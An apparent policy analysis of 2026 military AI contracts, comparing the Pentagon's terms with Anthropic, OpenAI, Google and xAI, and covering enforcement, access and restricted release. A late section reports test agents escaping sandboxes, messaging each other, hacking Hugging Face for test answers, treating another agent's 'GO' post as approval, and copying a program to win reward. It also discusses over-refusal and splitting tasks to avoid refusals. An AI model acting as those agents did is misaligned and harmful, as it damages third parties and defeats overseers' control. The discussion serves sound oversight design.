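The most important choice in a military AI contract is how to define the permitted uses. An "any lawful use" clause permits whatever the law allows, while a named prohibition rules out a particular use even if it is legal. Both kinds of contract forbid illegal uses, so the choice matters only for legal uses that the company does not want to support.

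#### From autumn 2025 to 27 February 2026

In the autumn of 2025, the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing how to put Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon wanted the right to put every version of Claude to "all lawful uses", both for itself and for its contractors and subcontractors. Anthropic's existing terms were stricter, and Fortune (2026) reported that they banned "lethal" or "kinetic" military applications. Anthropic eventually accepted the Pentagon's demand except for mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. If Fortune's account is right, this was a large concession.

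Anthropic gave the court practical reasons for the two exceptions. It repeated that Claude was too unreliable for autonomous weapons, and argued that in surveillance work Claude might collect far more information about people than its user intended, and so break privacy laws by accident. Amodei also objected on principle that mass domestic surveillance is incompatible with democratic values even where it is legal. Over a long contract, a better model could remove the worry about reliability, but it would strengthen Amodei's objection, because surveillance would work better.

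Hegseth's memo of 9 January told the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications", and to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days, or by 8 July (Department of War). LexBlog noted that the wording of the standard clause was not yet public. In early February, Michael complained to the press that a company cannot sell AI to the department and then stop it from doing "Department of War things".

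Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", but said other vendors had never raised such concerns. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses, and said he would otherwise designate the company a supply-chain risk. He also said he might invoke the Defense Production Act, a law that can compel companies to supply the government. Amodei called the two threats contradictory, because one implied that Anthropic was a danger and the other that Claude was essential. The threats are not entirely contradictory, since a customer may depend on a product and also fear that its maker will withhold it, but the Pentagon probably could not have carried out both for long.

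The Pentagon also sent new contract language, but Anthropic said in a statement quoted by Fortune (2026) that this language made "virtually no progress" on preventing either use. The text is not public, so outsiders cannot check whether that is fair. President Trump announced the ban on Anthropic at 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, more than an hour before the deadline. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement.

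#### What the other companies accepted

OpenAI's agreement permits the Pentagon to use its model for "all lawful purposes", with some limits. Where law or the department's policy requires a human, the Pentagon may not use the model to "independently direct autonomous weapons" or make other high-stakes decisions. It also may not use the model for "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. OpenAI said these terms offered more protection than any earlier agreement for classified work, including Anthropic's, and that it had asked the government to offer the same terms to other companies.

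The amendment announced on 2 March prohibits intentional domestic surveillance and states that the department understands this to include deliberate tracking with bought personal data. OpenAI also said the department had affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would not use the service without a new agreement. Brad Carson, the former Army official, told The Intercept (*OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings*, 2026) that he did not believe the contract contained that exclusion, because it would rule out urgent intelligence work on the war with Iran. OpenAI did not publish the clause, so the only evidence for it is the company's own statement.

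xAI accepted much more. A senior official said in February that one company had already agreed to "all lawful use" at any classification level, and a source identified it to Axios as xAI. By late February it had signed, as Common Dreams reported, citing the New York Times.

Google followed on 27 April by amending its contract to allow "any lawful government purpose" on classified networks. Under the contract, the model "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control", according to eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’*, which draws on The Information. But Google cannot veto lawful operational decisions, and it must help adjust the safety settings when the government asks. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, called this "aspirational language with no legal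 restrictions". He had spent two months trying to prevent the deal, Fortune (2026) reported. In February, Google had withdrawn from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review (Tom's Hardware). Google was evidently willing to turn down a particular weapons project, though it would not insist on a binding rule against such projects.

| Company | Basic permission | Stated limits | Who controls the safety settings |
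|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (final offer, which the Pentagon rejected) | All lawful uses, with two exceptions | No mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare | Anthropic trains the model but cannot alter it after delivery |
| OpenAI | All lawful purposes | No intentional domestic surveillance; no independent direction of autonomous weapons where law or policy requires human control | OpenAI, by its own account |
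| Google | Any lawful government purpose | "Should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight | Google adjusts them at the government's request |
| xAI | All lawful use | None made public | Not public |

Google and OpenAI describe their red lines in nearly the same words, but their contracts treat those lines quite differently. A company's public list of forbidden uses is therefore a poor guide to the terms of its contracts.

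### What "lawful" leaves open

The phrase "any lawful use" is only as precise as the law behind it, and US law leaves the Pentagon a great deal of discretion over autonomous weapons and bought personal data.

#### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, last issued in January 2023. *All Lawful Use*, a guest post by anonymous writers on the blog Astral Codex Ten, examined it with help from an expert in national security law. The directive requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate", and the US government has called this a flexible term whose meaning can differ between weapons and even between functions of one weapon. A commander who turns on a ship's missile defences and lets them fire automatically may be exercising an appropriate level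 of judgment, but this is much less clear for a commander who sends out a hundred armed drones for an hour.

OpenAI's contract bars the model from independently directing autonomous weapons "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The directive requires appropriate judgment, which may not be the same as control. If the department decided that a weapon needed no human control, the prohibition, on a literal reading, would not apply to that weapon.

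The directive requires the Pentagon to test autonomous systems rigorously in realistic conditions before deploying them, and OpenAI's contract repeats that requirement. But the Pentagon also writes the directive, interprets it and runs the tests. It can change the directive without asking Congress, because the directive is a policy rather than a statute.

#### Personal data that the government buys

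The police usually need a warrant to get a person's private records from a company, but the government can often avoid this by buying them. Companies sell detailed histories of where people go and what they read online, and US law places few restrictions on how agencies use them. According to Astral Codex Ten, the main enforceable exception covers certain phone location data, which the Supreme Court protected in 2018.

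Defence agencies have used this freedom. The Defense Intelligence Agency bought access to Americans' phone locations without a warrant, and the Pentagon told Senator Ron Wyden that the agency's lawyers had approved. Yet when asked whether the contract would let the Pentagon analyse commercially available data at scale, OpenAI's national security chief, Katrina Mulligan, replied that the Pentagon had "no legal authority to do this". The Intercept used Wyden's findings and a declassified 2022 intelligence report to show that she was wrong. If OpenAI's national security chief can misunderstand the law, a contract that simply refers to it will mislead other people too.

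AI lets an agency do more with such data. The old law protected people partly because nobody had the time to read everything. A person who takes ten seconds per message would need about 2,800 hours to read a million messages, well over a year of full-time work. A language model could read them far faster and combine them with location and browsing records.

#### One request under five wordings

A hypothetical case shows how much the wording matters. An analyst has a database of phone locations that the Pentagon bought from a broker, and asks a model to list everyone who attended a protest in Chicago and describe each person's habits.

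- *"Any lawful use" alone.* The analyst may go ahead if the department's lawyers find the request legal.
- *OpenAI's wording of 28 February.* The contract bars "unconstrained monitoring", and a lawyer could argue that a search limited to one city and one day is constrained.
- *OpenAI's wording of 2 March.* The ban on deliberate tracking with bought data seems to cover this request. But the published text does not define "tracking" or "surveillance", and Carson doubts that the Pentagon would call compiling dossiers from such data surveillance.
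- *Google's wording.* The phrase "without appropriate human oversight" comes after both surveillance and weapons. If it applies to both, then an analyst who checks the list might be all the oversight the contract asks for.
- *Anthropic's exception.* It bars mass surveillance of Americans, but the parties could disagree about whether a few thousand protesters make surveillance "mass".

The second OpenAI wording is probably the clearest of the five on this request, which suggests that the public criticism in early March improved the contract. The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" still leave a gap, because US agencies have long argued that they may keep Americans' data collected incidentally while watching foreigners. A former Pentagon official who worked on military AI told The Intercept that "intentional" was a "get out of jail free card". Anthropic's exception shows that a named prohibition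 can also be vague, so a ministry and its supplier should define the prohibition's main terms and test them on several cases like this one before signing.

#### Whether later changes in the law count

If Congress or the Pentagon relaxes a rule after the parties sign, the meaning of "lawful" may change with it. OpenAI says its contract refers to the relevant laws and policies as they exist today, so later changes would not loosen its limits. The contract gives the date of Directive 3000.09, which supports that reading for weapons, but the opening permission for "all lawful purposes" has no date. The expert Astral Codex Ten consulted thought OpenAI's reading was highly unusual and doubted that the permitted uses would stay the same if the law changed.

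Two sentences in the contract could remove most of this doubt. One would tie each limit to the law at signing or the law at the time of use, whichever is stricter. The other would confirm that the limits override the general permission if the two conflict. Neither sentence appears in the parts of the agreement that OpenAI has published.

### Three ways to enforce a limit

A company can enforce a limit through the contract, by training the model to refuse, or by running the service itself.

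If the customer breaks a limit in the contract, the company has a legal remedy. OpenAI said that it could terminate its agreement, as with any contract, if the government violated the terms. The threat of termination may deter a customer that values the service, but it cannot stop the first forbidden use. It also depends on the company finding out about the violation and being willing to confront a customer that can hurt it in other ways.

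A model can refuse a request when it is made, even on a closed network where nobody from the company is watching. But it has only the information the user gives it, so a request to trace 500 phones looks much the same whether the phones belong to enemy soldiers or American journalists. A user can also split a forbidden task into parts that look harmless. And training a model to refuse forbidden requests will make it turn down some legitimate ones.

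If the company runs the model on its own systems, it can add filters that block forbidden requests and update them as new problems emerge. The public version of Claude combines all three methods. OpenAI claims something similar for its Pentagon service, which runs only in the cloud. The service has a "safety stack" of filters and other protections around the model. OpenAI retains "full discretion" over this stack and says it can independently verify whether the Pentagon respects the company's red lines.

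OpenAI also argues that a cloud service could not power fully autonomous weapons, because those would need a copy of the model on the weapon itself. Astral Codex Ten disagrees, since a model in a data centre could steer a drone over a radio link as a human pilot does. An enemy can jam the link, and the delay would matter in a fast engagement, so keeping the model in the cloud makes autonomous weapons harder to build but does not rule them out.

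Control of the service is the strongest of the three methods, so a defence ministry might resist it. OpenAI's filters can protect its red lines further than the law does only by blocking some lawful requests, which would give the Pentagon less than the "all lawful purposes" it insisted on. OpenAI has not published the terms that would show whether the filters do this. Google avoided this conflict by agreeing to adjust its filters on request, so its limits depend mostly on the wording of the contract.

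### The dispute over "minimal refusal rates"

An "any lawful use" clause permits the government to use a model for any lawful purpose, but the model may still refuse some of those uses. The Pentagon tried to fix this in its negotiations with OpenAI.

In one document from the lawsuit, an updated contract labelled "P00003", the Pentagon asks OpenAI for a special version of its technology with "minimal refusal rates". The Intercept had requested only final, signed contracts, and nothing on the documents marked them as drafts. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that a Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon confirmed that this was the signed version. Hours later, after the reporters contacted OpenAI, the same lawyer told them to disregard the confirmation because the department needed more time to investigate.

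OpenAI spokesperson Nate Evans said that the company had "never agreed to contract language requiring 'minimal refusal rates'". He said the document was an earlier draft, and that OpenAI rejected the wording and the department removed it. The Pentagon later said that the phrase is not in any active contract, according to TechRadar's *Pentagon wanted an OpenAI system with fewer refusals*.

OpenAI's account is more likely than not to be right, but the evidence does not settle the matter. Government offices sometimes release the wrong file, and OpenAI would be taking a large risk by issuing such a specific denial if the signed contract could disprove it. A separate document, signed by both sides on 6 February, shows that OpenAI agreed to some version of P00003, but not which one. The Pentagon's statement is also weaker than OpenAI's, because it would be true even if an earlier contract had contained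 the phrase and a later one had replaced it. The government could settle this by releasing that one page of the signed version without redactions.

In both accounts, the Pentagon asked for the wording. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute thinks the wording probably meant a model with few or no safeguards. That is possible, but the Pentagon may simply have wanted a usable tool, since EdgeRunner's test showed how often ordinary models fail to answer legitimate military questions.

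The phrase would be a bad contract term in either case. "Minimal" is not a number, so neither side could prove a breach, and the simplest way for the supplier to comply would be to remove all refusals. A better clause would set a maximum refusal rate on an agreed set of legitimate questions and a minimum refusal rate on a second set of requests that military lawyers have judged unlawful. The supplier would then have to reduce refusals of legitimate questions while still refusing unlawful requests.

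### Who should decide

The argument for "any lawful use" is mainly about accountability. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can change the law or cut funding, but neither can dismiss the head of an AI company. The public also may not always share a company's objections. A supplier that can refuse to help with surveillance could later refuse to help defend an ally, perhaps because it has a new owner or a large market in the attacking country.

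Pentagon officials also made a practical argument, telling Axios that it would be unworkable to argue with Anthropic over individual uses before or after the fact. A commander has to know in advance that a tool will be available. If each supplier had its own limits, staff would have to remember which model they may use for which job, and could easily get this wrong in a crisis. The companies accept much of this. Amodei wrote that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. Under OpenAI's principles, as quoted by Broadband Breakfast, the role of companies is to "help inform those decisions, not make them alone".

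A supplier that turns down work decides only what it will sell, and the military can still do the job with something else. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, everyone in the case, including Anthropic, agreed that the Pentagon could stop using Claude and find a vendor that would allow all lawful uses. The supplier may also know about faults that the customer hasn't discovered. One person involved in the negotiations asked Axios to consider a model that might do something unpredictable once in a million times, and whether that one time could be catastrophic enough to rule out using it. An engineer who thinks it could be has a good reason not to supply the model for that purpose, even if the law permits it.

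A supplier's refusal is closer to a veto when the military has fewer alternatives. Hegseth's complaint about a veto had some merit in February 2026, when Claude was the only model on the military's classified systems and a senior official conceded that replacing it would be massively disruptive. By May the Pentagon had signed up enough other suppliers that a refusal from any one of them would have mattered much less. A ministry that worries about depending on one supplier may therefore gain more from adding a second than from strengthening a contract clause.

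The timing of a company's objections also matters. A written limit that both sides know before signing is an ordinary commercial term that the ministry can plan around, whereas a company that judges each operation as it happens is much closer to sharing command. The Pentagon claimed that an Anthropic executive raised concerns after the military used Claude in the raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic denied it, and Amodei wrote that the company had never objected to a particular operation. If the Pentagon's account is true, its worry was reasonable, but the remedy would be a clause barring the company from interfering in operations. Such a clause is compatible with both of Anthropic's exceptions.

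In response to the argument about accountability, Amodei says the government can legally assemble a picture of anyone's life from bought data only because Congress has not caught up with what AI can do. An official could answer that when Congress leaves something legal, that is also a democratic result, and no company has a mandate to correct it. This is a good answer when lawmakers have considered a question and chosen not to act. It is weaker for bought data, because lawmakers wrote most of the rules before anyone could analyse such records at this scale.

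Anonymous writers on Astral Codex Ten make a similar point about weapons. Human soldiers can refuse an illegal order, such as one to shoot at protesters, and leaders know it. An army of machines that always obeyed would remove that check without any change in the law. But a few companies' contract terms are weak protection against a tyrant, who could seize the technology or buy it from someone else. The argument therefore supports legislation more strongly than leaving the matter to suppliers.

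Congress could settle much of this for every company at once, which would remove the advantage of accepting looser terms. But as of late April 2026 it was far from passing any such limits, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). One proposal, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, is a "five-second rule" that would give the operator of an AI weapon at least a few seconds to think, so that human approval does not become automatic. The rule is crude and would be too slow against some incoming missiles, but testers could measure whether a weapon complies with it, which they cannot do for a requirement of "appropriate levels of human judgment".

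The two exceptions would also restrict the Pentagon to very different degrees. A ban on fully autonomous weapons could one day leave its forces slower than an enemy's, so it had a real military reason to resist that ban, at least in a contract that would outlast the current models. OpenAI reported that the Pentagon considers mass surveillance of Americans illegal and had no plans for it. If that is true, a clear written ban on such surveillance would not have prevented any operation, and the Pentagon's objection to it was only about who gets to write the rule.

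## Deciding how much access to give the system and the company

A limit in a contract has little force if neither side can tell whether the other is keeping to it. What each side can see and do depends on how they set up the system, which involves three kinds of access:

- what the model may read and do on military networks
- what the company may see, such as prompts, logs and classified data, and what it may change, such as filters and model versions
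- what the government may hold, such as a frozen version of the model, a copy of its weights, or the right to test it.

A system's access and its maker's access are separate, though easy to confuse. A model can have wide access to military data while its maker has none, and a company can watch every prompt to a model that can only answer questions. In the memo that justified designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk, Michael warned that the Pentagon would have to operate "a black box controlled by a hostile party". A black box is a system whose inner workings nobody can follow, which is true of every large language model. The government later conceded before the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California that Claude was no riskier than any other model in this respect. Control is a separate issue, and the court found no evidence that Anthropic had any control over Claude once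 it was deployed.

### What the model may read and do

The narrowest form of read access limits the system to a fixed collection of approved documents. Staff Sgt. Star, an Army chatbot for recruiters, works this way. MeriTalk reported that the Army built it in less than three months and that recruiters can ask it which waiver an applicant needs. If the chatbot gives a wrong answer, staff can look for the fault in a small set of documents. An enemy trying to plant false instructions would have to get them past whoever approves those documents. But someone has to keep the collection up to date, and the chatbot cannot help with anything outside it.

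A ministry can instead let the model open any file that the person asking may open. This fits the existing permissions, but most people can open far more files than they will read, and a model can search all of them at once. The broadest option is to give the model its own account with access to the whole network. That is the best way to discover, for example, that one base is short of a part that another is about to throw away. But users may learn things from the model that they have no right to read, and anyone who takes control of it gains access to the whole network.

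The ministry should decide what the model may do separately from what it may read. It can let the model only answer questions, prepare drafts, act after a person approves, or act alone. An assistant that reads every file but can write only to one officer's screen may be safer than one that reads a single stock list and can place orders. The ministry should set these limits in the network's permissions rather than in the model's instructions, because a model can fail to follow an instruction, but the network will normally block an order from an account that lacks permission to place one.

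#### How harmless records become sensitive

A model can combine documents to work out something that none of them contains, so controlling access to each document is not enough. MeriTalk reported a hypothetical example from military logistics given by Garrett Lee, who sells security products to the public sector for Broadcom. An organisation gives an AI system its maintenance schedules, supply chain information, equipment readiness data and deployment information, all properly protected. Someone then asks which units are most likely to have readiness problems over the next 60 days. The answer is a new assessment of where the force is vulnerable, and nobody has decided who may see it.

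Very simple reasoning can be enough to infer sensitive information from ordinary records. Suppose one record shows that a battalion's trucks are due for an overhaul in May, another that the spare parts will arrive in July, and another that the battalion deploys in June. An enemy with all three could work out when the battalion will be short of trucks. Intelligence analysts have always combined records like this, but a model does it in seconds and can do it for a clerk who only wanted to plan next month's deliveries.

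A security office cannot review every combination of datasets in advance. Four datasets form 11 possible groups of two or more, and 20 datasets form more than a million. The office can keep especially revealing datasets apart, such as deployment dates and equipment faults, and have testers ask the questions an enemy would ask. It can also treat any answer that draws on several sources as more sensitive than the sources themselves until a person has reviewed the answer.

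Each of these precautions makes the tool less useful. A logistics commander ought to ask Lee's question too, so a ministry that blocks it everywhere loses much of the system's benefit. The ministry would probably do better to let the commander's staff ask it on a classified network, and to keep the records needed to answer it off the unclassified one. The same reasoning applies to logs, because a month of a headquarters' prompts could reveal what it is planning even if no single prompt is secret.

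### What the company may see

Anthropic sees almost nothing of how the Pentagon uses Claude. The main argument for this arrangement is that it protects secrets. A company that never receives the prompts cannot leak them, and a foreign spy gains little by recruiting one of its engineers. But the company also does not learn how its product fails in the field or whether anyone is breaking its rules. Scientific American raised the possibility that Claude, running in Palantir's software, could be picking out people of interest while no one at Anthropic can say where analysis ends and targeting begins.

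OpenAI took the opposite approach and promised that engineers and safety researchers with security clearances would be "in the loop". To check whether the Pentagon respects its red lines, OpenAI must see some of the prompts or at least the results of its filters, but it has not published which of these it sees. A company with this access can discover misuse and fix faults sooner. However, the access also means that more people know military secrets and puts a supplier in a position to judge its customer's operations.

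As a compromise, the ministry can keep complete logs and send the company examples of failures with the secrets removed. The company then learns about most faults without reading operational traffic. But the ministry chooses the examples, so it could easily hold back the ones that show a forbidden use. This arrangement therefore helps improve the product but does little to enforce the company's limits.

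Mondaq warns suppliers that they may receive sensitive government information through proposals, installation and technical support, even if the software runs entirely on the customer's machines. They may need a separate secure environment for that information. For example, a soldier who reports a fault by emailing a screenshot could show the company information that an agreement was meant to keep from it.

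### What the company may change

A deployed Claude model is static, so Anthropic can change it only by supplying a new one. Michael's memo warned that Claude could "drift", or get worse as Anthropic added new data, but the court found nothing to support this for a model already in service. OpenAI can also update the filters around its model, so its service can behave differently even if the model stays the same.

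Live updates let the company block a new way of manipulating the model within hours of its discovery. But a new filter may also block legitimate requests during an operation, and the ministry's earlier test results no longer apply to the service its staff are using. The contract could require the company to test each filter on recorded requests and get the ministry's approval before deploying it. It could also allow emergency changes that expire after a day unless the ministry renews them. In both cases, the ministry needs a way to restore the previous filter immediately.

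New features need the same approval as new filters. Brandon Dixon, co-founder of the security company Ent, described how human resources staff at a hospitality company uploaded sensitive records through WhatsApp after the app added Meta's AI. Their employer had approved WhatsApp but not the AI.

Anthropic and the Pentagon also disagree about whether the company asked for a say in individual operations. Michael told the court that, at a meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its red lines. In its brief to the appeals court, Anthropic (2026) denied ever saying that it wanted a role in approving operations. Both may be describing the same conversation, in which the Pentagon took what the company meant as flexibility to be a demand for a veto. Either way, a phone call would be a poor way to decide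 on exceptions, because the person who answers cannot see the operation they are supposed to judge.

### What the government may hold

A frozen version is a copy of the model that nobody changes. It lets a ministry keep using exactly what it tested and refuse a replacement until it has tested that too. But at a hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas pointed out that the military will soon need a newer model, because "AI three months from now will be totally different from the AI of today", as quoted in Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). He is right that freezing a model does not remove the need to trust its maker, since the maker trains the next one, although a system that drafts travel forms could work well for years without being replaced. A frozen model also keeps its weaknesses, so an enemy who finds a way to manipulate it can keep doing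 so.

Test access is the right to run the ministry's own tests on every version before accepting it. It puts little burden on the company, and the Pentagon already has it for Claude. The evaluators give the model prompts that resemble real tasks and compare its behaviour with baselines and with human responses. Anthropic does not supervise the tests and only responds to feedback. The court noted that the government never explained why such tests would miss hidden biases. They could miss some biases, because a model might behave badly only in a rare situation that no tester thought of. In the other case, the appeals court gave more weight to the fear that the company might manipulate Claude's design, according to the Associated Press' *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026).

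Holding the weights gives a government the most independence. The government can train the model further on secret data and keep using it after a dispute with the company. It still has to inspect the model mostly by testing it, because reading the weights does not reveal what the model will do. It also needs engineers who can do the training and testing. The company would hand over its most valuable asset and give up every technical limit on the model's use, because whoever holds the weights can train the model to stop refusing requests.

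The military can avoid this negotiation by using open models, because their makers publish the weights. DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* quotes Michael as saying the Pentagon now has "multiple different paths with open source and proprietary" models for its classified networks. A supplier that changes its mind cannot withdraw an open model. But an enemy can also download the model and practise manipulating it for months before trying the military's copy.

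### Where the model runs

These choices tend to come in packages, depending on who owns the computers.

| | Company's own cloud | Classified network run by a cloud provider | Weights held by the government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can update it | The company, whenever the contract allows | The company supplies a new model; the provider and the ministry test it | The ministry, if it has the engineers |
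| Who can switch it off | The company or the ministry | The ministry or the provider; the company can only withhold the next version | The ministry |
| Who can inspect its use | The company and the ministry | The ministry, and the provider if the contract allows | The ministry |
| Where a thief could get the weights | The company's systems | The company's systems or the provider's data centre | The company's systems or any government site with a copy |

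The company's cloud is the cheapest option and keeps the model up to date, but it makes the ministry depend on the company every day. A classified network prevents the company from interfering and keeps prompts secret, but somebody has to build it first. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Anthropic's early lead at the Pentagon came partly from a partnership that American intelligence agencies formed with Amazon in 2013, which opened Amazon's cloud to classified material. OpenAI's Pentagon service combines features of both arrangements, handling classified work while OpenAI runs the filters.

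Government-held weights can also work where there is no connection to a data centre, such as on a submarine. An enemy who captures a device holding the weights may get the model, which is a reason for caution besides OpenAI's worry about autonomous weapons. Fixed sites add risk too. If each of ten sites independently had a 1% chance of a theft in a year, the chance of at least one theft would be nearly 10%.

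No arrangement protects the copy of the system that stays with the developer. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI's own agents got administrator access to part of the company's cloud infrastructure in July 2026 and could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. A foreign intelligence service might be able to get similar access. A ministry that spends heavily on protecting its own copy should also ask how the company protects the one it keeps.

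For office work, the company's cloud is probably good enough. For intelligence and targeting, the military can get most of what it needs without taking the weights by using a frozen version of the model on a classified network, with logs that the ministry controls and a right to test each replacement. Holding the weights makes more sense where a service has to keep working through a lost connection or a dispute with the supplier, and an open model may be enough for that.

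### When agents left their tests

The break-in at OpenAI was part of the most serious of several incidents in 2026. The company was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. It intended the agents to stay in isolated environments, many of which had no internet access or way to communicate. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents found ways to leave each other messages from May onwards, and also reached the internet. In July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to look for answers to their test.

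The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, Axios reported. They also got into an application belonging to a customer of another company, Modal Labs. Most of the agents already had the correct answers. They had read about the test online and wrongly believed that the scoring required more, so much of the attack could not have improved their scores.

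OpenAI had several chances to notice earlier. An internal team saw an agent using the message board in late May, and saw agents going online without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, but the staff on call decided the test did not need to stop. In early July the agents' activity caused an outage. OpenAI repaired the affected system and restarted the tests without understanding what the agents had been doing. Another alert on 19 July led to a full investigation.

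Hugging Face had discovered the intrusion itself and disclosed it on 16 July. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, noted that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and found they had already been revoked.

Afterwards, OpenAI isolated the weights of the model mainly responsible, delayed large training runs and separated its test systems more strictly from the internet and from each other. It now monitors the written reasoning of its more capable models whenever they use tools in training or tests. After the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI is also training its models to stop when a task is impossible and to distrust instructions from other agents.

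The independent research firms METR and Redwood Research published their own analysis, but OpenAI had asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period leaves out the warnings in May and June and the final week of intrusions into OpenAI's own systems. The explanation of why staff missed the warnings therefore comes mostly from OpenAI itself.

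Anthropic and Meta have had the same problem as OpenAI. In the weeks after the attack, both disclosed that their models had hacked real systems during pre-release tests, Axios reported.

#### What this implies for a military

The attack can't tell us how often a military assistant would do something similar, because OpenAI had asked its agents to hack and had given them weaker safeguards than its customers get. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The agents that drove the attack also used an extremely large amount of reasoning on their tasks. When OpenAI later repeated the test with the public ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software, it found that the tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold.

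That last result is less reassuring for a military than for an office that uses ChatGPT. The improvement came from protections around the model, and a version on a classified network may not have the same ones. The monitor on Claude Gov, for example, cannot intervene. A buyer should ask which protections come with its version and repeat the test with only those in place. A 100-fold reduction may also leave many failures. If agents attacked other systems in 10% of difficult runs without protection, they would still do so ten times in 10,000 such runs with it.

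Some of the causes are also likely to occur in military work. An agent told to find a spare part that no longer exists faces much the same problem as one given an unsolvable test question. Military software also breaks, and several agents may share a network. A closed network would keep them off the internet, but the other systems on it matter far more than Hugging Face's.

In one training run, an agent that was supposed to recreate a program found a way to copy the original instead, and received a high reward. A ministry that scores only the final result when it tests a system would also pass such an agent. It needs to examine how the agent got the result, at least in a sample of successful runs.

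These incidents are strong evidence that a capable agent may go far beyond its task and that its makers may not notice for weeks. They don't show that models want to harm their operators. Some agents read the message board and refused to join in, and a few tried to stop others from copying private data. None of the incidents involved a model in military use, and they are very little evidence about chatbots that have no tools.

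### Granting privileges step by step

A ministry can limit this risk by giving an agent more freedom only after it has done well with less. In a hypothetical example, an army brigade wants an AI assistant to help supply its units with fuel, spare parts and medical stores.

| What the assistant may do | Evidence the brigade needs first | Worst reversible error | Worst irreversible error | Who can stop it |
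|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read documents and answer questions | Accurate answers on the brigade's own records, and a check of what combined answers reveal | A wrong stock figure, which an officer corrects | An enemy learns which units are short of vehicles | The network administrator, by closing its account |
| Draft orders | Drafts at least as good as those of experienced clerks given the same requests | A clerk sends an order for the wrong part and cancels it | A clerk misses a wrong blood type, and a patient dies | The clerk, by not sending the draft |
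| Act with approval | Months of drafts that needed few corrections, and approvers who catch planted errors | A lorry takes the wrong load and has to turn round | An approved convoy drives into an ambush | The approver, or the duty officer for all orders |
| Act unattended | A long record of approved orders, including under false reports and lost connections, and successful shutdown drills | Hundreds of wrong orders that staff have to reverse | A unit runs out of ammunition during an attack | The duty officer at any hour, and automatic limits in the ordering system |

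Even read-only access can cause irreversible harm, because a secret cannot be taken back once an enemy learns it. The brigade should therefore check whether secrets can be inferred from combined records before the assistant is allowed to read them, rather than waiting until it begins to place orders.

The move from drafting to acting with approval changes the person's job. A clerk has to handle a draft to send it, while an approver may only press a button. In an eight-hour shift, an approver has nearly five minutes for each order if there are 100, but only 29 seconds if there are 1,000. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon policy adviser, told DefenseScoop that users need training against automation bias, the tendency to leave too much to machines. The brigade can measure this bias by planting faulty orders and counting how many the approvers catch. If they catch only half, the brigade should slow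 the assistant down before giving it more to do.

The approval also has to come from a person. During the Hugging Face attack, one agent hesitated because it thought running code on the company's systems was unauthorised. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as permission. The brigade's ordering system should accept approvals only through a channel that no agent can write to.

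An assistant needs far more clean trials before it acts unattended than before the earlier steps, but the damage also depends on how quickly someone notices a fault. If an assistant that places 60 orders an hour goes wrong and nobody looks for four hours, it places 240 orders in that time, or 40 if the ordering system allows only ten an hour. OpenAI's 30-minute response limit would allow another 30 orders at the faster rate, so the ordering system should pause the assistant automatically while staff investigate an alarm.

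The brigade could let the assistant reorder printer paper and oil filters without approval after a few months, but require approval indefinitely for blood and ammunition. One argument for going further is that staff under attack may have no time to approve anything, and a unit that waits for fuel is also in danger. A sensible answer is to authorise some emergency deliveries in advance, with fixed quantities and destinations, so that the assistant chooses only when to send them.

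When the supplier replaces the model, the new version should not automatically get the old one's access. It can start by drafting orders alongside the old version while clerks compare the two. If the drafts differ on one order in 50, the clerks can investigate those differences before they let the new version place any orders.

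## Deciding whether governments get the strongest models first

In 2026, a ministry could no longer always buy the strongest AI models. Anthropic and OpenAI began withholding some of them, or their most dangerous abilities, from most customers, mainly because of worries about hacking. A model that finds unknown flaws in software can help defenders repair them or help intruders exploit them, so whoever gets it first has a head start at both.

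### How restricted release works

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) says Mythos had found thousands of serious zero-day vulnerabilities, or flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in a line of video software code that automated tools had tested five million times. Outsiders could not check the total, because publishing unrepaired flaws would help attackers. But the maintainers have patched these two, so they were evidently real.

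In a restricted release, the company gives a small group of selected users a version with weaker safeguards and offers everyone else a version that refuses more. It bases access on who the user is because a hospital's security team and a criminal gang might make the same request, and a filter that checks only the request has to allow both or block both.

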